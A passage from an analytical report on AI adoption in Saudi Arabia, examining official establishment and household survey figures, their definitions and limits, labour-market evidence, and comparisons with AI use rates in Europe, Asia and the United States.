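| Transport and storage | 38.3% | 44.4% | +6.1 |
| Professional activities | 39.2% | 43.9% | +4.7 |
| All establishments | 27.6% | 33.1% | +5.5 |

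The three leading sectors increased their lead. The overall rate is much lower because most establishments are in sectors that use less AI. In 2024 the rate was 25% in wholesale and retail trade, 25.8% in construction and 20.1% in arts and entertainment.

The rates for small sectors are less precise. GASTAT's 2023 sample had 595 establishments in finance and 738 in education, according to its *Methodology and Quality Report* (2026). With simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the 2025 difference between the two sectors would be about 5 points. The measured difference was 1.9 points, so it isn't clear which sector was ahead. The rises of more than eight points since 2024 are less likely to be due to chance.

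### What counts as a firm using AI

For the 2024 round, GASTAT sampled 47,893 establishments and interviewed them by phone or in person, according to its *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics for Establishments* (2026). The sample included every establishment with at least 50 employees. GASTAT chose smaller ones, including those with a single employee, at random within groups defined by activity, region and size.

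GASTAT calculates the AI rate as a share of establishments that use the internet. Because 98.1% of establishments had internet access in 2025, the rate is only slightly lower as a share of all establishments, at about 32.5% instead of 33.1%.

The methodology report gives no response rate, and a passage on checking the data refers to a "Disability Survey", evidently left over from another document. GASTAT's table of the 2023 sample has no row for public administration, so the results probably don't cover ministries.

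GASTAT's *Survey of ICT Access and Use by Establishments 2024*, the questionnaire for that round, defines AI as a branch of computer science that designs machines able to understand their surroundings and carry out tasks requiring some intelligence. Its examples include chatbots, machine translation, speech recognition, warehouse robots and drones. The interviewer then asks whether the establishment used AI during the year for any of seven purposes:

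- marketing or sales
- production or services
- business administration
- logistics
- IT security
- accounting or financial management
- research and development

This definition is much wider than "tools such as ChatGPT". The examples under IT security include facial recognition for logging in, so a firm could count as an AI user even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot. The questionnaire sets no minimum level of use, so a firm that processes a few invoices with AI counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Arab News and Saudi Gazette reported the overall rate but not how many firms used AI for each purpose.

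### Why firms and workers give different answers

The 33.1% is the share of establishments that use AI, not the share of workers who do. If a town had ten shops with three employees each and one hospital with 970, and only the hospital used AI, 9% of establishments would use it, but 97% of the town's workers would have an employer that did. If the hospital's only AI were software that sorts X-rays, hardly any of those workers would use it themselves.

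Conversely, an employee can count in CST's figure for work when the employer doesn't count in GASTAT's. For example, a shop assistant might translate a supplier's message with ChatGPT, but the owner may not know about it or may not think of it as something the business does.

GASTAT could fill much of this gap by adding a question on how many employees used AI for work. Its questionnaire already covers how many used a desktop computer, laptop or tablet for work at least once a week.

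### Use that employers don't know about

The best evidence on unofficial use comes from the University of Melbourne's study, but the published figures combine 47 countries. Across the survey, 58% of employees intentionally and regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were the most common kind, used by 70%, compared with 42% for tools from their employer, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*.

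In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 57% of employees said they concealed their use of AI, and almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive information into public chatbots. If employees in Saudi Arabia behave at all similarly, some firms that told GASTAT they didn't use AI had staff who did.

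There is no good Saudi figure for unapproved AI use at work. CST's list of purposes doesn't separate approved from unapproved use, and GASTAT surveys firms, which can't report use they don't know about. Measuring unapproved use would require an anonymous survey of employees that includes enough foreign workers to represent the workforce, since they hold most of the jobs.

### AI in job advertisements

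Few advertisements for professional jobs in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar mention AI, but the share has nearly tripled since 2022. The recruitment platform GulfTalent found that 3.4% mentioned AI duties, skills or tools in the first half of 2026, up from 1.2% in 2022, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site.

Even this small share overstates the demand for people to use AI tools. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, only 31% of the AI-related jobs involved using AI, while 35% involved introducing it into organisations, 25% selling it and 9% building it. If the same split held in early 2026, about one professional vacancy in a hundred was mainly for using AI.

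The growth was concentrated in technology and finance, and AI barely appeared in job advertisements for construction, retail, healthcare or hospitality, according to Middle East AI News' *AI now features in 1 in 30 new Gulf jobs*. This broadly matches GASTAT's ranking of sectors. AI also appeared twice as often in advertisements for senior leaders as in those for staff who don't manage anyone.

These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about Saudi Arabia. They combine three countries, and the UAE, where AI use is much higher, could account for much of the total. Job advertisements also tend to leave out skills that employers take for granted or expect people to pick up on the job. For example, few employers would mention ChatGPT in an advertisement for a secretary, even if the secretary ends up using it every day.

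### Has AI made Saudi firms more productive?

Nobody appears to have measured this well. Middle East AI News ran the headline "91% of Saudi firms seeing AI pay off, SAP survey finds", but SAP sells business software with AI features, so it has an interest in that result. A manager's impression that AI pays off is also much weaker evidence than a change in output.

Academic research on this is at an early stage. AlKhabbaz, Aljohani and Alharbi (2026), in *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, surveyed 330 Saudi nationals about their use of generative AI and their concerns about it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and theirs leaves out foreign workers. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) examines what makes 106 public-sector employees intend to use AI in decisions. Neither study was designed to measure productivity.

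National statistics are too coarse to show an effect of the likely size. Suppose that 13% of workers use AI for work and that it makes each of them 5% more productive, a figure chosen only for illustration. If they produce as much as the average worker, total output rises by:

13% × 5% ≈ 0.65%

A gain like that would be worthwhile, but too small to distinguish from the effects of changes in prices, population and government spending. GASTAT reported that business revenues grew by 2.3% in 2025 and that firms' spending on pay and benefits grew by 6.0%. It didn't separate firms that use AI from those that don't.

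GASTAT probably already has the data for a better test. Its questionnaire for establishments covers AI use, the number of employees, total sales and spending on goods and services. Comparing sales per employee between users and non-users would be a start, although well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI. A better test would follow the same firms over time and check whether those that adopted AI improved more than similar firms that didn't. GASTAT should be able to do this for medium and large establishments, because it includes all of them in its sample every year.

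### Has it cost anyone a job?

Labour market data show no clear sign of it. Most sectors increased their net hiring in 2025, according to Jadwa Investment's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026), which attributed much of the growth to a growing population's demand for services. The employed share of all residents aged 15 and over rose slightly, from 64.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 64.6% a year later.

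Among Saudi citizens, however, that share fell from 47.4% to 45.3%. CST's AI adoption rate doubled between 2024 and 2025, but unemployment among Saudis also fell, from 7.8% to 7.5%, because fewer people were looking for work. If AI were pushing many people out of their jobs, we would expect at least some of them to look for new ones and be counted as unemployed.

Young people often start in junior office jobs, whose tasks AI can partly do, so their unemployment rate is useful to watch. Among Saudi women aged 15 to 24, it fell from 24.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 20.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Among men of that age, it barely changed, from 13.6% to 13.8%. The later figures come from Gulf News' *Saudi unemployment falls to 6.4% in Q1 2026*. These rates also vary with the season and government hiring rules, so they don't rule out that AI has replaced some junior jobs. Data on hiring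 by occupation and age would be better evidence, particularly for jobs such as translation and customer service.

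## How does Saudi Arabia compare with other countries?

Official figures for 2025 suggest that AI use was more common in Saudi Arabia than in the European Union (EU) as a whole, but less common than in the leading European countries. Across the EU, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) gives national rates from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark. Norway, which is outside the EU, had Europe's highest rate at 56%, according to *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

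The table adds official figures from other parts of the world. The Japanese rate is from *個人におけるAI利用*, a chapter of the 2026 white paper by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The American rate is from Census Bureau data in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The South Korean rate is from the country's science ministry, as reported by DigitalToday, a South Korean technology site. The Chinese rate is from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), as reported in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

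| Place | Share using AI | Share of whom | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (early 2026) | 58.8% | Online panel aged 15–69 | Ever |
| United States (June 2025) | 57% | Adults, counting anyone in their household | Past two months |
| Norway (2025) | 56% | People aged 16–74 | Past three months |
| Denmark (2025) | 48.4% | People aged 16–74 | Past three months |
| Saudi Arabia (2025) | 45.2% | Internet users aged 10–74 | Not published |
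| South Korea (2025) | 44.5% | South Koreans, ages not reported | Not reported |
| China (December 2025) | 42.8% | Whole population | Not reported |
| EU (2025) | 32.7% | People aged 16–74 | Past three months |
| Türkiye (2025) | 17.2% | People aged 16–74 | Past three months |

The order of the rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the rates have different denominators and periods of use.

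### How definitions change the order

South Korea is the clearest example, because its government published at least three rates for 2025. Besides the science ministry's 44.5%, a survey by the broadcasting regulator and a research institute found that 38.9% had used generative AI (Son, 2025). A third survey, of 2,500 people aged 19 to 69, put the rate at 78.1% for October to December, according to the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun. Depending on the survey, South Korea is anywhere from six points behind Saudi Arabia to 33 points ahead. Age explains only part of the difference between the surveys. Even if nobody outside the 19–69 range used AI, 78.1% for that range and 44.5% overall could both be right only if the range covered just 57% of South Koreans.

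Smaller choices matter too:

- In Finland, 46% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, but Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026) gives 41% for ages 16 to 89.
- In Croatia, the rate was 32% of internet users, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Usage of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Households and by Individuals* (2025), but 27.5% of all people.
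- In China, 602 million users were 42.8% of the population but 53.5% of the 1.125 billion internet users.

AI use is more common in China than in Saudi Arabia, although China's rate is lower in the table because the two rates have different denominators. The estimated 13.4 million AI users in Saudi Arabia are about 38% of all residents, assuming that nobody outside CST's age range uses AI. China's rate is about five percentage points higher among all residents and eight points higher among internet users.

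Japan's 58.8% is probably too high. Its ministry surveyed members of an online panel and added 15- to 19-year-olds for the first time. Without them the rate was 52.2%, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026), a Japanese summary of the white paper. To raise the rate by 6.6 points, teenagers must have made up at least 14% of the sample, even if all of them had used AI. Their share of the population in the survey's age range is probably smaller, because they cover only five of its 55 years and Japan has an old population.

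The choice of survey panel may affect the results even more. In the ministry's previous round, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, 81.2% of Chinese respondents had used generative AI, while CNNIC reported a rate of 17.6% of the population for the end of 2024.

The American figure has a different problem. The Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI, so the 57% includes people who never use it but live with someone who does. Suppose every adult lived with one other person and the two took up AI independently. An individual rate of 34% would then be enough to produce the 57%:

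1 − (1 − 0.34)² ≈ 0.56

In practice, people who live together tend to have similar habits, so the individual rate was probably somewhere between 34% and 57%.

### A Saudi rate for ages 16 to 74

The easiest difference to correct is age, because CST's sample starts at 10 and Eurostat's at 16. Applying CST's age-group rates to the population figures used earlier gives 10.72 million AI users among the 24.7 million residents aged 20 to 74, or 43.4%. The 16- to 19-year-olds are harder to place, since CST doesn't separate them from younger children. If they are 40% of the 10–19 group, or 2.0 million people, and use AI at that group's average rate:

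(10.72 + 2.0 × 53.4%) / (24.7 + 2.0) ≈ 44.2%

That is one percentage point below the published rate. If 70% of the 16- to 19-year-olds used AI, the result would be 45.4%, so the choice of starting age makes little difference.

Saudi Arabia's young population explains much more of the gap. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, compared with 33% of those aged 25 to 64 and 7% of those aged 65 to 74. If the EU had Saudi Arabia's mix of ages, its overall rate would be about 39% instead of 32.7%. Age therefore explains roughly half of Saudi Arabia's 11.5-point lead.

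The same calculation gives a rate of about 55% for Saudi residents aged 16 to 24 and 42% for those aged 25 to 64. Young people in Saudi Arabia were less likely to use AI tools than young Europeans, and the Saudi lead came from older adults. Many of those adults are foreign workers, a group that CST seems to have undercounted, so I am somewhat suspicious of that lead.

### Differences in wording and timing

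Eurostat asks only about using tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to create content like text, images, programming code or videos, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Someone who only looks things up with ChatGPT might not count that as creating content. Finding information was by far the most common purpose in CST's results, so Eurostat's wording could well have produced a lower Saudi rate.

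Timing could matter more than age or wording. Most EU countries run the survey between April and June and ask about the previous three months, so the 32.7% describes roughly the first half of 2025. CST could have interviewed people at any time that year. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, AI use rose by 15 points in Norway, according to NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026), and by 17 in Finland. In Latvia it rose by 23.1 points among internet users, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026). At those rates, AI use would grow by 10 to 15 points in eight months. If CST did its interviews in December, the delay alone could explain the whole Saudi lead over the EU.

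If Saudi Arabia were surveyed with Eurostat's question, age range and timing, its rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 45%. That range runs from slightly below the EU average to about the level of Ireland (44.9%), which is a little below Finland, Estonia and Malta. Euronews (2025) counted 13 European countries with rates above 40%, so Saudi Arabia could be among them or well behind them. The true rate could also be above 45%, as Deloitte's Saudi surveys suggest, but most of the known differences between Eurostat's survey and the one behind the 45.2% figure suggest a lower rate.

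Microsoft's estimates for 2025 are more than twice as high for the UAE as for Saudi Arabia. The United Kingdom is harder to compare. Deloitte (2025) described its combined rate of 58% for Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "markedly higher than in the UK or European markets", but the UAE probably raised that rate considerably. A single survey run in every country would allow a better ranking. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but Saudi Arabia isn't one of them.

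### Was Saudi Arabia ahead of the United States?

Some coverage of the 21.5% figure in 2025 ranked Saudi Arabia above the United States, using numbers attributed to Statista, a company that republishes statistics from many sources. This comparison is weak because two numbers on the same chart may come from unrelated surveys, and a reader can't tell from the attribution to Statista who asked the question, whom they asked or what they counted as use.

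Other evidence suggests that AI use was more common in the United States than in Saudi Arabia. In the round of the Japanese ministry's survey that began in late 2024, 68.8% of American respondents had used generative AI. That figure is probably too high, for the same reasons as the Chinese result, but it is more than three times CST's 2024 rate of 21.5%. Even the low estimate of 34% from the Census Bureau's household data is well above CST's rate, though it refers to June 2025. Microsoft also estimated a higher rate for the United States than for Saudi Arabia in the second quarter of 2026. Any American rate below 21.5% probably described an earlier year or a narrower kind of use, such as daily use.

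### Was the growth unusual?

Other countries matched Saudi Arabia's fast growth. The table compares changes over about a year, using odds (users per non-user) as well as percentages. The Turkish rates are from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI usage among individuals, businesses in Türkiye doubles* (2026). The Japanese rates exclude teenagers to match Japan's earlier survey.

| Place | Period | Share using AI | Change (points) | Growth in share | Growth in odds |
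|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 17.6% to 42.8% | +25.2 | × 2.4 | × 3.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024 to 2025 | 21.5% to 45.2% | +23.7 | × 2.1 | × 3.0 |
| Japan | Winter 2024–25 to early 2026 | 26.7% to 52.2% | +25.5 | × 2.0 | × 3.0 |
| Latvia | 2025 to 2026 | 35.1% to 58.2% | +23.1 | × 1.7 | × 2.6 |
| Türkiye | 2025 to 2026 | 19.2% to 37.6% | +18.4 | × 2.0 | × 2.5 |
| South Korea (user panel) | 2024 to 2025 | 24.0% to 38.9% | +14.9 | × 1.6 | × 2.0 |
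| Finland | 2025 to 2026 | 41% to 58% | +17 | × 1.4 | × 2.0 |
| Norway | 2025 to 2026 | 54% to 69% | +15 | × 1.3 | × 1.9 |
| South Korea (internet survey) | 2024 to 2025 | 33.3% to 44.5% | +11.2 | × 1.3 | × 1.6 |

Türkiye's 2025 figure of 19.2% is two percentage points above the rate Eurostat published for the same year. The Turkish statistics office may have calculated its figure as a share of internet users only, which would explain the gap if about 90% of people were online.

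The periods don't match exactly. Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025, so there is no earlier EU rate to compare with CST's 21.5%, and the European rises in the table mostly came after the Saudi one. The periods for China and Japan are the closest to the Saudi period, and the odds of use in both countries grew at least as much as in Saudi Arabia.

These results make CST's doubling a little easier to believe. Latvia's survey follows Eurostat's published method and covered 5,237 people in 2025, and it found that the odds of using AI grew almost as fast as in CST's survey. But people everywhere were becoming more familiar with AI, so better recognition of the tools could have raised the rates in all of these surveys. Comparisons with Microsoft's data are also inconclusive. Microsoft found faster growth than either official survey in South Korea, but slower growth than CST in Saudi Arabia.

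China's growth has since slowed. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that CNNIC counted more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026, over half of the population. The number of users grew by about 100 million in the first half of 2026, after growing by roughly 350 million in 2025. If Saudi use follows a similar path, the 2026 edition will show a smaller rise than the last one. Its figure will also be compared with much higher rates abroad, such as Norway's, which was already 69% in 2026.

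### Women's lead is the real exception

In the EU, 35% of men used generative AI, compared with 30% of women. Men led in 21 EU countries, and women led only in Estonia, Slovenia, Lithuania and Croatia, according to Euronews (2026). In Latvia, men were ahead by 3.7 points in 2025, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *One-third of the resident population of Latvia already uses artificial intelligence*. Women in Türkiye were ahead by 0.9 points in 2026, far less than Saudi women's lead of 13.4 points.

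Finnish data give some support to the idea that this lead has much to do with the makeup of the male population. Finnish men were ahead overall in 2026, at 62% compared with slightly over half of women. Statistics Finland found a clear male lead among people with only basic schooling, but hardly any gap among those with higher education. The gap between the sexes can evidently vary a lot between social groups, so a country where 61% of the men are foreigners might well have an unusual national gap.

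### Less work and more study

Saudi Arabia also looks unusual in what people use AI for. The table shows percentages of all respondents in each survey, not just AI users. The EU figures are from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

| Place | Work | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, internet users (2025) | 7.8% | 17.0% |
| EU, people aged 16–74 (2025) | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| Latvia, internet users (2025) | 15.5% | 8.2% |
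| United States, adults' households (June 2025) | 20.9% | 11.7% |

By these figures, people in the EU were about twice as likely as people in Saudi Arabia to use AI for work, but people in Saudi Arabia were nearly twice as likely to study with it. Some of the difference in study comes from CST's younger sample. About 1.6 million of its AI users were under 16, on the same assumptions as before. If all of them studied with AI, so did about 3.5 million older people, or 13% of residents aged 16 to 74, which would cut the gap with the EU by about half. CST's category is also broader, covering education in general, whereas Eurostat counts only formal education, such as school or university.

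The difference in work use probably has more to do with the questionnaires than with actual use. Eurostat sorts use into private, professional and educational purposes, which avoids the overlap between "work" and "writing" in CST's list. In Türkiye, where the survey categories resemble Eurostat's, about 14% of people used generative AI for work in 2026 (37.3% of the 37.6% who used it at all).

People commonly use AI to look things up in Saudi Arabia, the United States and China. In the United States, 35.1% of adults said someone in their household searched for information with AI, close to the 36.5% of Saudi internet users who did so themselves. In China, 76% of generative AI users asked it questions, compared with the 80.8% of Saudi AI users who looked for information.
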